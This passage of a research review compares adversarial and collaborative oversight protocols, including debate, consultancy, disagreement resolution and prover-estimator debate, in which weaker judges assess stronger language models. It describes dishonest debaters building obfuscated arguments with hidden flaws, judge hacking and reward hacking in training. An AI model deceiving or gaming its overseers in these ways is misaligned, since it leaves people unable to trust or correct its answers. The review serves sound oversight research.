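# Collaborative and adversarial protocols for getting truthful answers from language models when the judge cannot verify them

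## What is the problem, and what makes a protocol adversarial or collaborative?

Scalable oversight is the study of how people or weaker AI models can supervise AI systems whose work is too hard for them to check. One branch deals with single questions, where a strong language model gives an answer and a less capable judge has to decide whether to believe it. Researchers have proposed several procedures that use more than one strong model to help the judge. Some make the models argue against each other, and others ask them to settle their disagreement together. Peer prediction procedures involve no argument and instead score each model's answer by how much it helps a third party predict what other models will answer.

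*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes a typical question. A large gene has dozens of exons, the stretches that end up in the finished genetic message. Patients who lack some of the central exons make a garbled protein, and their organs slowly waste away. A proposed drug binds to the unedited RNA copy and makes the cell skip one more exon, so that the remaining ones join up and read correctly. Which of these plays no part in the therapy: a lariat, R-loops, a polyA tail, or antisense? Suppose one strong model answers R-loops and another answers the polyA tail, each with five clear steps of reasoning. A reader with no training in molecular biology cannot answer the question or tell which of the ten steps is false.

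That reader is the *judge*, the person or weaker model that must give the final verdict on an answer it cannot fully check. The stronger models are *consultants*, or *debaters* when they face an opponent. A *protocol* is the set of rules for who speaks when, what each model should aim for, and what the judge sees. The *verification gap* is the difference between what the judge can check and what someone would have to check to know that the answer is right. In the gene example, the judge can check whether a model's five steps are coherent, but would need to know how cells edit RNA to be sure of the answer. Jiang and colleagues tell their judge to rely on coherence and not on knowledge of the subject.

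### Hidden texts and harder reasoning

To test whether a protocol works, experimenters need questions whose answers they already know. They then have to create the verification gap themselves, which they do in two ways.

Researchers can create an *information gap* by hiding a text from the judge. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used reading-comprehension tasks in which the debaters read a long article and the judge did not. The judge saw the question, two possible answers and the passages the debaters chose to quote, and a tool confirmed that the quotations were genuine.

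A *capability gap* remains when the judge sees everything but reasons less well than the consultants. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, the task is to make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each exactly once, and to pick the correct intermediate result from a list. The judge, a small model called GPT-4o-mini, saw the whole puzzle and picked 6. The correct choice is 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. Of the two consultants, GPT-4o also picked 6 and Claude Sonnet 4 picked 3/7.

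A protocol that works when the judge lacks a text may not work when the judge lacks the debaters' ability. A debater can close an information gap by finding and quoting the decisive sentence, but the gene question has no such sentence. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage over a single adviser shrinks once the judge can see the passage, which suggests that part of the gain came from retrieving evidence and not from better checking. Jiang and colleagues call the information gap a poor proxy for the capability gap because a clever enough falsehood can mislead even a judge who knows the subject. A hidden text does resemble some real work, such as approving a summary of documents too long to read. But the long-run worry is about systems that reason better than their supervisors, and the capability gap is a closer model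 of that situation.

Capability gaps are harder to build, and they vary widely in size, so the phrase "weak judge" means little without a measure of the gap. Elasky and colleagues measured it by having the debater and the judge each solve the tasks alone. On a set of abstract grid puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. In one of their programming pairs, the debater solved 73.7% and the judge 65.2%, so the judge was nearly as capable as the debater. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater and judges ranging from people without expertise to small and large models. They relied on public leaderboards to show that the debater was stronger, a measure they call limited.

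### What a protocol has to beat

The simplest baseline is a judge who sees only the question and the candidate answers. A protocol is useful only if it makes the judge more accurate than this. When the debaters can read a text that is hidden from the judge, this comparison overstates the benefit of debate, because the debaters' quotations give the judge information that the baseline judge lacks. For those tasks, Kenton and colleagues also tested a judge who could read the article, which gives a rough estimate of how much accuracy could improve.

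In *consultancy*, one consultant argues to the judge for one answer, and in most versions the judge may ask questions. Julian Michael and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as a baseline for debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in much the same position as the judge.

Many experiments, however, assign the consultant its answer at random, so it argues for the wrong one half the time. This makes consultancy easy to beat. Suppose a question has two options, and the judge cannot tell good arguments from bad ones and accepts the consultant's answer 80% of the time. The judge will be right in 80% of the cases where the consultant defends the right answer and in 20% of the others, or 50% overall. The total is 50% whatever the acceptance rate. In a debate, someone always defends the right answer. In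 *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) say that a win for debate over this baseline amounts to finding that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. Kenton and colleagues had conceded this weakness in their own experiment.

The obvious fix is *open consultancy*, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend. In the 2024 experiment, the consultant, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, chose correctly on 84% of the text questions that had no hidden article. The same judge, still accepting 80% of answers whether or not they are right, would now score about 70% without getting any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. For this reason, Elasky and colleagues used open consultancy as their main baseline.

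Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias* that random assignment gives an experiment equal numbers of cases in which the consultant is right and wrong. The wrong ones are the cases that matter for safety. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues add that open consultancy looks good largely because current models mostly choose the correct answer, which later models might not do. Both baselines are informative, but a win over a consultant with randomly assigned answers is weak evidence.

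In *double consultancy*, two consultants argue for opposing answers without interacting, and the judge reads both, which removes the one-sidedness. Jiang and colleagues gave each consultant five turns, the same limit as in their interactive protocols, and shuffled the order in which the judge saw them. Since the judge hears both sides in debate and in double consultancy, any advantage debate has must come from the exchange between the debaters.

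A judge could also skip the protocol and trust the stronger consultant. Recchia and colleagues used questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time, and told participants that the model was mostly but not always right. Anyone who accepted every answer would have scored 75%, so a protocol that leaves people at 70% makes them less accurate than trusting the model would. The same baseline applies when two models disagree. On the contested questions that Jiang and colleagues took from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 60.3% of the time and GPT-4o the remaining 39.7%. A judge who knew which model to side with could score 60.3% by always choosing Claude's answer.

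Trusting the model provides a baseline for accuracy but no protection against false answers. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary protocol called OpenTrust, in which the model chooses its answer freely and the judge always believes it. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so OpenTrust would look excellent even though it involves no oversight.

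### The line between adversarial and collaborative

The best-known protocol is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Many variants have followed, and their names overlap confusingly. It is clearer to classify them by whether a model gains when its partner loses, whether it may change its answer, and what the judge can see.

In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) express the gain from debate in formulas. Let Y be the right answer to a yes-or-no question, Y_A and Y_B the answers of debaters A and B, and Y_J the judge's verdict.

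- In competitive debate, A receives P(Y_J = Y_A), the probability that the judge sides with A. B receives the same for its own side, so one debater's gain is the other's loss.
- In consensus-seeking discussion both receive P(Y_A = Y_B), the probability that they agree.
- In collaborative debate each receives I(Y; m | X₀, M), the amount by which its message m reduces uncertainty about the right answer, given the starting information X₀ and the earlier messages M.

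Only the last of these includes the right answer Y. A competitive debater does well by convincing the judge and a consensus-seeker does well by agreeing, whatever the truth is, so both protocols need something outside the payoff to favor true answers. The case for debate rests on the hope that true claims are easier to defend, in which case competition need not mislead the judge.

Jiang and colleagues focus on whether a model may change its answer. In their version of competitive debate, each model defends its first answer to the end, so the judge always receives a dispute. In their alternative, *disagreement resolution*, the two models look for the *crux*, the premise or step that causes their disagreement, and at every turn each may keep its own answer or adopt the other's. The judge then usually receives an agreed answer. If both models have settled on the wrong one, the result is an *agreement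 trap*, in which neither model argues against the answer and the judge gets no warning from them.

| Protocol | Does a model gain when its partner loses? | May it change its answer? | What the judge sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive debate | Yes | No | Two opposing cases |
| Proposer-critic debate | In some versions | No | One answer and a second model's assessment |
| Consensus-seeking discussion | No | Yes, with agreement as the aim | Mainly what the models came to agree on |
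| Collaborative debate | No | It may admit the other's sound points | The whole transcript, disagreements included |
| Disagreement resolution | No | Yes, by adopting the other's answer | A shared answer, or the dispute that remains |

Proposer-critic debate can be collaborative or adversarial. In the version that Elasky and colleagues tested, the critic may agree with the proposer and both can win. Other versions reward the critic only when the judge rejects the proposer's answer.

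### Instructions, rewards and the other "debate"

Most of the table describes the instructions researchers give the models. In the experiments of Jiang and colleagues, and in those of Chen and colleagues, the models receive no reward. The researchers prompt already-trained models to "win" or "seek the truth". Rewarding a model for reducing uncertainty about Y would require knowing Y, and the judge does not know it. So a collaborative protocol of this kind depends on models following instructions. Jiang and colleagues say they assume that consultants generally do so, and they consider both protocols vulnerable to a model that is fundamentally dishonest.

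In training, a model's reward can conflict with its prompt. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) gave a critic a prompt that called it an honest broker and told it to confirm correct solutions. The judge was consulted eight times per solution, and if six verdicts favoured the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25. A critic that followed its prompt and confirmed a correct solution therefore lowered its own reward. A protocol with collaborative wording can thus have adversarial rewards, and it is the rewards that shape the later behaviour of a model in training.

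In this literature, "debate" can also mean what *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) calls multi-agent deliberation, in which several models exchange reasoning over a few rounds to reach a better answer, often by majority vote. This doesn't require a weaker party who has to be convinced. Elasky and colleagues distinguish it from debate before a judge, while Chen and colleagues call both multi-agent debate. A result about one is at best indirect evidence about the other, because a group of peer models can improve its average answer without making that answer easier for an outsider to check.

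### How experiments keep score

Papers in this field report different measures, and a judge can look good on one and useless on another. For example, if 80 of 100 answers are correct, a judge that approves everything is right 80% of the time but catches none of the 20 errors. A second judge flags 30 answers as wrong, 15 of them correctly, so it misses 5 errors and rejects 15 correct answers. Its *precision* (the share of its flags that are justified) is 15/30, and its *recall* (the share of errors it catches) is 15/20.

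| Measure | What it is | Approves everything | Flags 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of verdicts that are right | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| F1, on errors | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 0 | 0.60 |
| F2, on errors | The same, with more weight on recall | 0 | 0.68 |
| Macro-F1 | Average of the F1 on wrong answers and the F1 on correct ones | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | Correlation between verdicts and truth, from −1 to 1 | 0 (by convention) | 0.49 |

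Accuracy does not distinguish these two judges. It is adequate for Jiang and colleagues, whose judge picks one answer from a list. Chen and colleagues ask whether a response contains a mistake and use F2, because missing a mistake is worse than flagging a correct response. Elasky and colleagues chose macro-F1 because consultancy biases judges towards approval, which would inflate accuracy when most answers are correct. In their 2026 training runs, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews coefficient to detect *judge hacking*, where a model wins approval by exploiting the judge's errors. The coefficient falls whether the judge becomes too lenient or too harsh. A ten-point gain on one of these metrics is not equivalent to the same gain on another.

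Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object to judge accuracy for a different reason. They argue that oversight is supposed to reward honesty, so one should measure the consultant's reward. Their *agent score difference* is log p(true) − log p(false), where p(true) is the judge's belief in a consultant arguing for the right answer and p(false) is its belief in one arguing for the wrong answer. If the judge believes the honest consultant with probability 0.8 and the lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. Under OpenTrust the judge believes both completely, so the difference is zero regardless of how accurate the verdicts are.

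## How does each protocol run, and what is each model told to do?

All of these protocols except peer prediction, which needs no conversation, can run on the same question. In an invented example, a housing tribunal's rules say that a landlord must serve a notice "at least 14 clear days before the hearing", and the hearing is on 20 March. The question is whether the last day to serve it is 5 March or 6 March.

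Lawyers counting clear days leave out both the day of service and the day of the hearing, so the fourteen days run from 6 to 19 March and the right answer is 5 March. Model A gives that answer. Model B answers 6 March, because 20 minus 14 is 6, and says that "clear" only means that weekends count. The judge can read the rule and count days, but has never seen the term "clear days". The two answers differ only on whether the day of service counts.

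In double consultancy, A and B never read each other's arguments, so the judge gets two separate explanations, one about the day of service and one about weekends. Jiang and colleagues gave each consultant five turns to make an opening argument, repair its weak points, reply to a skeptical judge, try again to close the gaps, and give a simple explanation. On the puzzle of making 24, GPT-4o defended its wrong answer, 6, and ended by comparing 3 + 3 to the seasoning in a recipe. It had no equation that reached 24 with all four numbers, and the other consultant had no chance to point this out.

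### Competitive debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out debate as a game for two models and a human judge. Both models see the question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and uses a rule to pick a winner. The paper's example of such a rule is "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

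Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on vacation. One model proposes Alaska and the other proposes Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows this one line of argument and doesn't cover other considerations, such as the beaches. It ends when one model resigns because it expects that no further statement would change the judge's mind. If the first model drops Alaska halfway through and proposes Hawaii, it loses, because the second only had to show that Bali was better than Alaska. Irving and colleagues admit that this is unnatural for people, who learn from each other as they talk, but they are describing models at the end of training, which they assume already use the best arguments available. They also intended debate mainly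 for training, after which the models could state their answers without debating.

In the 2018 game the two models may give the same answer, but later experiments usually assign them opposing sides. Kenton and colleagues called the debaters Alice and Bob, told each which of two answers to defend, and by default ran three rounds. A debater first reasons in private and then writes an argument, and the judge sees only the argument. With simultaneous turns, both debaters write after reading the earlier rounds. With sequential turns, the second debater also reads what the first has just written, which gives it the last word. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in judge accuracy between the two formats. In their main experiments the debater model drafted four versions of each argument and selected the most persuasive one, so the debaters were optimizing for persuasion even without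 training.

Jiang and colleagues, whose debaters defend their own first answers, allowed five rounds of at most 150 words each.

In the tribunal example, A would argue that clear days exclude the day of service and that serving on 6 March leaves only 13 days in between. If B didn't concede, it would repeat that "clear" is about weekends, and perhaps add that A is reading a condition into the rule that isn't there. The judge then has both cases and knows that the dispute is about the meaning of "clear". This is more useful than two unconnected explanations, but the judge still doesn't know what the word means.

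Some objections are much easier to check. When Jiang and colleagues ran the number puzzle as a debate, GPT-4o again defended 6 and claimed that 3 × 7 + 3 = 24 was a simpler route. Claude Sonnet 4 replied that this used only three of the four numbers. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, repeated that point in its reasoning and chose the correct answer. Claude's reply had reduced this dispute to counting four numbers, which a small model can do.

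### Letting a model choose its side

Assigned sides force one model to defend an answer it might not give on its own. Kenton and colleagues therefore also studied *open debate*, where one debater, the protagonist, defends its preferred answer and its opponent defends the other. If B is the protagonist and picks 6 March, the opponent has to argue for 5 March. The transcript looks the same to the judge as before. Kenton and colleagues reused their existing debates, labeling as protagonist whichever debater defended the answer that the same model gave when asked the question alone. This let them measure how often the judge rejects the stronger model's own mistakes. For future work, they suggest letting both debaters choose freely, in which case both could argue for the same answer.

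In the version of proposer-critic debate that Elasky and colleagues tested, both models already have that freedom. Only the proposer solves the problem. The critic reads the solution and commits to agreeing or disagreeing with it before the speeches begin. Both models then give two rounds of simultaneous speeches, during which they may not change position, and the judge decides whether the solution is correct. In a shorter version without speeches, the judge sees only the solution and the critic's opening position.

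Suppose B is the proposer and answers 6 March. A critic familiar with legal usage disagrees and tells the judge to count the days between 6 and 20 March. If A had proposed 5 March, the same critic could have agreed, whereas a competitive debater would have had to attack a correct answer. But a critic who shares B's misunderstanding will agree with B, so the judge will hear no objection to 6 March.

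The judge also has a different task here, which is to decide whether one solution is right. A judge who rejects 6 March doesn't learn the correct date by doing so, but the verdict is enough to serve as a reward for the proposer, which is how Elasky and colleagues intend it to be used.

### Discussion until the models agree

No model has to win a consensus-seeking discussion. Chen and colleagues based their version on a procedure that Yilun Du and colleagues published in 2023. Each model first answers alone, then reads the other models' answers and reasoning and revises its own answer. The discussion stops when the answers match.

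Chen and colleagues assume in their formal model of the protocol that the judge receives only the part of the exchange that the models agree on. In the tribunal example, B might accept A's point about the day of service, or A might drop it because B's subtraction looks simpler. Either way, the judge gets one date with one explanation. If the date is 6 March, the explanation may be only the subtraction, and the judge would have no reason to wonder about the word "clear".

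### Disagreement resolution

Jiang and colleagues also let the models change their answers, but require them to examine their differences first. The idea comes from human mediation. A mediator helps the parties find their main point of disagreement and acknowledge what is valid in each other's case, until the dispute is narrow enough for them to settle without a ruling.

Their other source is *double crux*, a technique for two people who disagree, described in a 2016 post on the forum LessWrong. Each looks for a claim that their answer to the main question depends on, and together they try to find one that both answers depend on. For A and B, the obvious one is that the day of service counts. If it does, A should move to 6 March, and if it doesn't, B should move to 5 March.

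The exchange begins with each consultant answering alone and giving its reasoning. For their experiments, Jiang and colleagues kept only the questions on which the two answers differed and one of them was right. There are then at most five turns, each with four steps:

1. Each consultant compares the two latest arguments, extracts the crux, and updates its confidence in the two answers.
2. It keeps its own answer or adopts the other's. The more confident it is in an answer, the more likely it should be to hold it.
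3. It writes a new argument, which becomes part of the transcript.
4. If the two answers now match, the exchange stops.

If the consultants still disagree after the fifth turn, the judge receives the dispute.

The prompt is looser than this scheme. Jiang and colleagues tell the consultant that it is a "PhD-level domain expert" reviewing its own earlier solution, and they never use the word "crux". The consultant has to list every concrete conflict with the other solution, such as a number that differs or an unstated assumption. For each conflict, it states whether its own argument or the other consultant's is stronger, or declares a tie. It then decides whether to change its answer, with no instruction to reach agreement. Finally, it restates its reasoning in four to six steps and reports low, medium or high confidence.

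Listing every conflict is easier than finding the crux, the step that decides the question. A consultant could concede several minor points to its partner and switch answers without ever settling that step. The prompt also allows any listed option as an answer, while the formal scheme allows only the two in dispute.

#### Four moves and three endings

Jiang and colleagues sort a consultant's turns into four named types of move, based on whether the consultant had the right answer before and after each turn.

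| Move | Before the turn | After the turn | In the tribunal example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Right | Right | A keeps 5 March |
| Recovery | Wrong | Right | B adopts 5 March |
| Overthinking | Right | Wrong | A adopts 6 March |
| Stubbornness | Wrong | Wrong | B keeps 6 March |

If A persists and B recovers, both hold the right answer, and the exchange ends in *truth consensus*. If A overthinks and B is stubborn, both hold the wrong answer, which is the agreement trap. Any other combination leaves them divided, and if they are still divided after the last turn, the exchange ends in *disagreement collapse*. The researchers need the answer key to apply these labels, because persistence and stubbornness look identical during the exchange.

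Because the consultants answer simultaneously, they can also swap answers, and in the number puzzle they did so twice. In the first turn, GPT-4o switched from 6 to Claude's 3/7, while Claude switched to 6. Claude's stated reason was that its own solution was overly complex and 6 was more natural. In the second turn, both switched back. In the third, Claude kept 3/7, and its response noted that 3 × 7 + 3 leaves one 7 unused. GPT-4o adopted 3/7 again, and the exchange ended in truth consensus.

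The two models could easily have settled on the wrong answer. If GPT-4o had kept 6 at the first turn, they would have agreed on 6 and stopped before either noticed the unused number. GPT-4o's stated confidence would not have helped, because it was high at all three turns, for 3/7, then for 6, then for 3/7 again. Such switching was typical of GPT-4o, which changed its answer in 86% of its moves across the experiments, compared with 46% for Claude.

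Jiang and colleagues also tried stronger wording, adding a paragraph about how agreeable to be, but it made little difference, at least for these models. On the GPQA science questions, they told one consultant to make the other party feel validated and ready to agree or, in another run, to state disagreements plainly and put correctness first. The judge was right on 84 to 86 of the 126 questions in every case, compared with 85 under the normal prompt, and the mix of the four moves barely changed.

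#### What the judge receives

The consultants talk to each other without a mediator, and the judge, which the prompt calls an "adjudicator", comes in only at the end. In the pseudocode, the judge gets the complete transcript. The published prompt tells the judge to read the entire conversation but includes only each consultant's latest answer and reasoning, the number of turns used, and whether the two agree.

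The judge then checks each line of reasoning for logical leaps and checks that the definitions, units and intermediate results are consistent with the final answer. If the consultants agree, the judge can confirm their answer or choose any other option. If they disagree, it picks the stronger case or rejects both.

In the tribunal example, a truth consensus gives the judge two explanations of why the day of service doesn't count, while an agreement trap gives it two explanations of why "clear" concerns weekends. Either pair can pass every check on that list, because an explanation that applies a false definition consistently is still coherent.

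### Collaborative debate

Chen and colleagues designed their protocol for finding errors in a model's work, so suppose now that a third model has answered 6 March, and A and B have to say whether that answer contains an error. Each first decides alone. If they agree, their verdict stands without any exchange or judge. This saves computation, but a mistake that A and B share goes unexamined.

If they differ, the debate begins, with A still defending "error" and B still defending "no error". The rest of the instruction changes. Chen and colleagues describe the task as "collaborative truth-seeking with adversarial robustness" and tell each debater to expose decisive errors on either side, adopt valid points from the other, and converge on the best-supported conclusion.

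Each debater starts with private reasoning. It picks two to four tests that could settle the question, applies each to both sides, and looks for its opponent's strongest correct point. It then writes an argument for the judge. The argument must report whether each side passed each test, support its claims with quotations, and present and respond to the opponent's strongest point. It must also include a *self-audit* that names one way the argument could be wrong. The debater ends with a verdict and a confidence between 0 and 1.

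A tool checks the quotations, as in the reading tasks of Kenton and colleagues. The judge sees a quotation marked as verified if it matches the task text exactly, and otherwise as unverified, with a warning that it may not be trustworthy. Irving and colleagues had earlier proposed letting debaters reveal small parts of material too large for the judge to read, and noted that debate works only if what they reveal cannot be a lie. The check catches invented text but not misreadings, so if A and B both quote "at least 14 clear days before the hearing" and one of them misreads it, both quotations will still be marked as verified.

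If B follows these instructions well, it will concede in its argument for 6 March that only 13 days remain on A's reading. Its self-audit might add that B has assumed "clear" refers to weekends, and might give a confidence of 0.55. The judge would then learn of the weak step from the model that relies on it. A competitive debater has an incentive to hide such a step. But the self-audit helps only if B has some sense of which step is weak. If B is confident in its assumption about weekends, it can meet the requirement by naming a trivial risk.

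The instructions can also conflict, because B has to both defend its assigned verdict and converge on the best-supported one. If a test goes against its side, B should plan "a revision or boundary condition", but the prompt doesn't specify whether B may give up its verdict altogether. Chen and colleagues also tell the debaters that they face penalties for repetition and unsupported claims, but the judge's prompt doesn't include these penalties. They tell the judge only to give the strengths and weaknesses of each answer, the key evidence, and a choice.

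The judge reads every public argument from every round, so the models can't drop a disputed point before the judge sees it, as they can in a consensus-seeking discussion.

The table compares the instructions and what reaches the judge.

| Protocol | Each model's instructions | May it concede? | What the judge sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double consultancy | Make the best case for its own answer | No | Two separate cases |
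| Competitive debate | Convince the judge of a fixed answer | No | All the arguments, always for opposing answers |
| Open debate | The same, but the protagonist picks its answer | No | The same as in competitive debate |
| Proposer-critic debate (Elasky and colleagues) | Proposer: solve the problem and defend the solution. Critic: agree or disagree, and argue for that position | No, but the critic may agree from the start | One solution, the critic's position and both models' speeches |
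| Consensus-seeking discussion | Read the other answers and revise towards a shared one | Yes | In the formal model, only what the models agree on |
| Disagreement resolution | Decide who is stronger on each conflict, then keep or change the answer | Yes, at every turn | The conversation, with the latest answers and reasoning set out and a note on whether they agree |
| Collaborative debate | Defend an assigned verdict, expose errors on both sides and adopt valid points | On single points; the prompt leaves open whether it may drop its verdict | All public arguments, with each quotation marked as verified or unverified; nothing if the first verdicts match |

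## Do the theoretical arguments favour competition or collaboration?

Competitive debate has the stronger theorems, but they require a judge who can settle the last small claim in a dispute. In their original form, they also require debaters with unlimited computing power. The arguments for collaboration are about judges who cannot settle that claim. Most of these arguments assume that the models cooperate, which is part of what the protocol is meant to ensure.

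### The case for competition

Irving and colleagues base their case for debate on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A debater with a false answer has to defend every step of its argument because its opponent can refute the argument by showing that one step is wrong. They therefore want a single exposed flaw to decide the debate, even if the losing side made other convincing points. They think the claim needs to be tested in each setting, and they support it with a result from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems.

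In their model, the judge is an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, the judge can solve only the problems in a class called P. If one model supplies an answer with evidence, the judge can also handle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. For example, the judge can check the factors of a large number by multiplying them. If a second model argues against the first, the judge can find out whether the first has a claim that survives every possible reply.

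Each further round adds another layer of claim and reply. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory and unlimited time. Irving and colleagues prove that for each such problem there is a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal play by the debaters produces the right answer.

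Their example is counting the primes below a very large number. The judge can test whether one number is prime but has no time to test them all. To see how debate helps, suppose a debater called Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. Asked to split her count between the two halves of the range, she claims four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Her opponent, Bob, knows that the first count is right and challenges the second. Alice then claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob challenges the second count again. After two more challenges, Alice has to defend the claim that 15 is prime, which the judge can test and reject. Each challenge halves the range, so four settle a claim about 16 numbers and 20 would settle a claim about a million.

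The judge has so little to do because Bob does the searching. At every step he has to know which half Alice has miscounted, and for a large enough range no practical computer could work this out. Irving and colleagues assume that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so the difficulty of Bob's task does not affect the theorem.

The theorem also assumes that the judge decides the final claim correctly. Irving and colleagues call their result an analogy, and they worry that human judges may stick to a false statement they already believed. They argue that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' abilities limit what debate can do, but they don't know whether people are above it. A judge doesn't always need to know the subject. In a dispute about a proof thousands of pages long, the debaters might narrow their disagreement to one inference whose logic a layperson can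 follow even when the terms are unfamiliar. But the tribunal dispute in the previous section narrows to whether "clear days" include the day of service, which is a question of usage that logic alone won't answer.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

The assumption of unlimited computing power mattered in practice. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described tests of debate with human debaters and judges. They changed the rules to fix several problems, but they had no fix for *obfuscated arguments*. A dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate.

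Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate the problem of obfuscated arguments with an example about prime numbers. A fast test can show that a number is not prime without revealing its factors, and if the number is the product of two large random primes, nobody knows an efficient way to find them. Suppose Alice claims that such a number is prime. She divides the candidates for its smaller factor into ten intervals and claims of each one that it contains no factor. Bob has run the test, so he knows that one of the ten claims is false, but he can't tell which. When he challenges an interval, Alice divides it into ten smaller ones. Unless Bob guesses correctly at every step, the debate ends with a small interval that contains no factor, and Alice wins.

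The honest debater loses even though both debaters know that the number is not prime. So when debaters have realistic limits, refuting a lie can be much harder than telling it.

One remedy is to require complete arguments. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras describe debates in which the side with the right answer has the higher expected payoff even if its computing time is limited. The debaters must write out the whole argument in steps that a person can judge. But as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, the full argument can be far too long to produce even when the model's own reasoning is short. The prime-counting debate was attractive because nobody had to write out the whole argument.

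### Making the liar find the flaw

*Prover-estimator debate*, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose in the 2025 paper, keeps the step-by-step narrowing but changes who has to find the error. Alice, the prover, states her answer and breaks the argument for it into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely the subclaims are to be true, rather than choosing one to challenge. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She breaks that subclaim up in turn, and this repeats until the last round, where a human judgement replaces Bob's estimate.

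Alice earns a reward if she correctly names the direction of an error in Bob's probabilities, and a larger error earns her more. If she names the wrong direction, she loses an amount calculated the same way. She also receives a small initial reward that depends on how likely Bob thinks her answer is. Bob loses whatever Alice gains in the later rounds.

In the prime example, Bob no longer has to find the flaw to win. He can say that exactly one of the ten intervals contains a factor and that each is equally likely to be the one. This rejects Alice's conclusion while giving each of her subclaims a 90% chance of being true. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either. If she picks an interval at random and says that Bob's estimate is too low, she is right nine times out of ten and gains 0.1, but the tenth time she loses 0.9. Ignoring the scaling of rewards between rounds, she gains nothing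 on average.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results about this game. The first protects the judge against a dishonest prover. For any strategy Alice might use, Bob has a strategy that needs limited extra computation and keeps her average reward close to what she should get for her share of right answers. This holds even if her argument is obfuscated. The second result protects an honest prover. She can secure a known minimum reward against any Bob if she can answer all her own subclaims and her argument is *stable*.

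In a stable argument, small doubts about the subclaims produce only a small doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most an ε probability of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε probability of being wrong, where ρ is fairly small. For example, if two-thirds of studies find a drug effective and Alice claims that a majority do, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be flawed for the majority to disappear, so ρ is 4. An argument with ten steps that must all hold has a ρ of 10, because the doubts about the steps can add up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare a stable argument to software with many overlapping tests, where a reviewer can doubt any single test and still accept that the code works.

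The protocol rejects true answers that have only unstable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. Even with stable arguments, the honest prover's guaranteed reward shrinks by a factor of ρ at every level of subclaims. With a ρ of 4 and five levels, the guaranteed reward is 1/4,096, while the last round alone can be worth up to 1, so training would have to learn from a very weak signal.

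Bob's computation also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, and with ten subclaims its formula contains a factor of about a billion. The training guarantees assume a method that reaches the game's equilibrium. The theory is also recent and still receiving basic corrections. A July 2026 revision fixed an error in the main theorem that came from the original definition of stability.

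Prover-estimator debate nevertheless does answer the problem of obfuscation, by showing that competition need not reward a debater for hiding a flaw. But a person still has to judge the final claim correctly, as in the 2018 theorem.

### Debate as cheap talk

Chen and colleagues begin with a judge whose only information is what the models write. In their formulas, competitive debaters are rewarded for winning the verdict, consensus-seeking debaters for agreeing, and collaborative debaters for adding information about the right answer.

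They compare competitive debate to *cheap talk*, a kind of game that the economists Crawford and Sobel analysed in 1982. In cheap talk, one party sends messages to another who has to make a decision, and a false message is as easy to send as a true one. For example, a seller can say that a used car is in good condition whether or not it is, so the buyer may as well ignore the claim. If the buyer will ignore it, the seller has no reason to describe the car accurately. This is a *babbling equilibrium*, in which the messages carry no information and neither party can do better by changing only its own behaviour.

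In a competitive debate about the tribunal deadline, A gains if the judge chooses 5 March and B gains if the judge chooses 6 March, whichever date is right. Both can claim that lawyers agree with them. Since neither the payoffs nor the available messages depend on the truth, there is an equilibrium in which the arguments don't depend on it either.

Chen and colleagues turn this into a comparison of error rates. Their judge is ideal, in the sense that it knows how the models behave and draws the best possible conclusion from what it reads. Let R₀ be this judge's error rate when it has seen only the models' initial answers and reasoning. They prove three propositions:

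- *Competition:* at the equilibrium that is worst for the judge, the error rate after a competitive debate is exactly R₀. It can't be higher, because the judge could ignore the debate, and babbling does nothing to lower it.
- *Consensus:* a judge who receives only what the models agree on can do no better than one who receives the whole exchange. It does worse if the missing disagreements would sometimes have changed its verdict.
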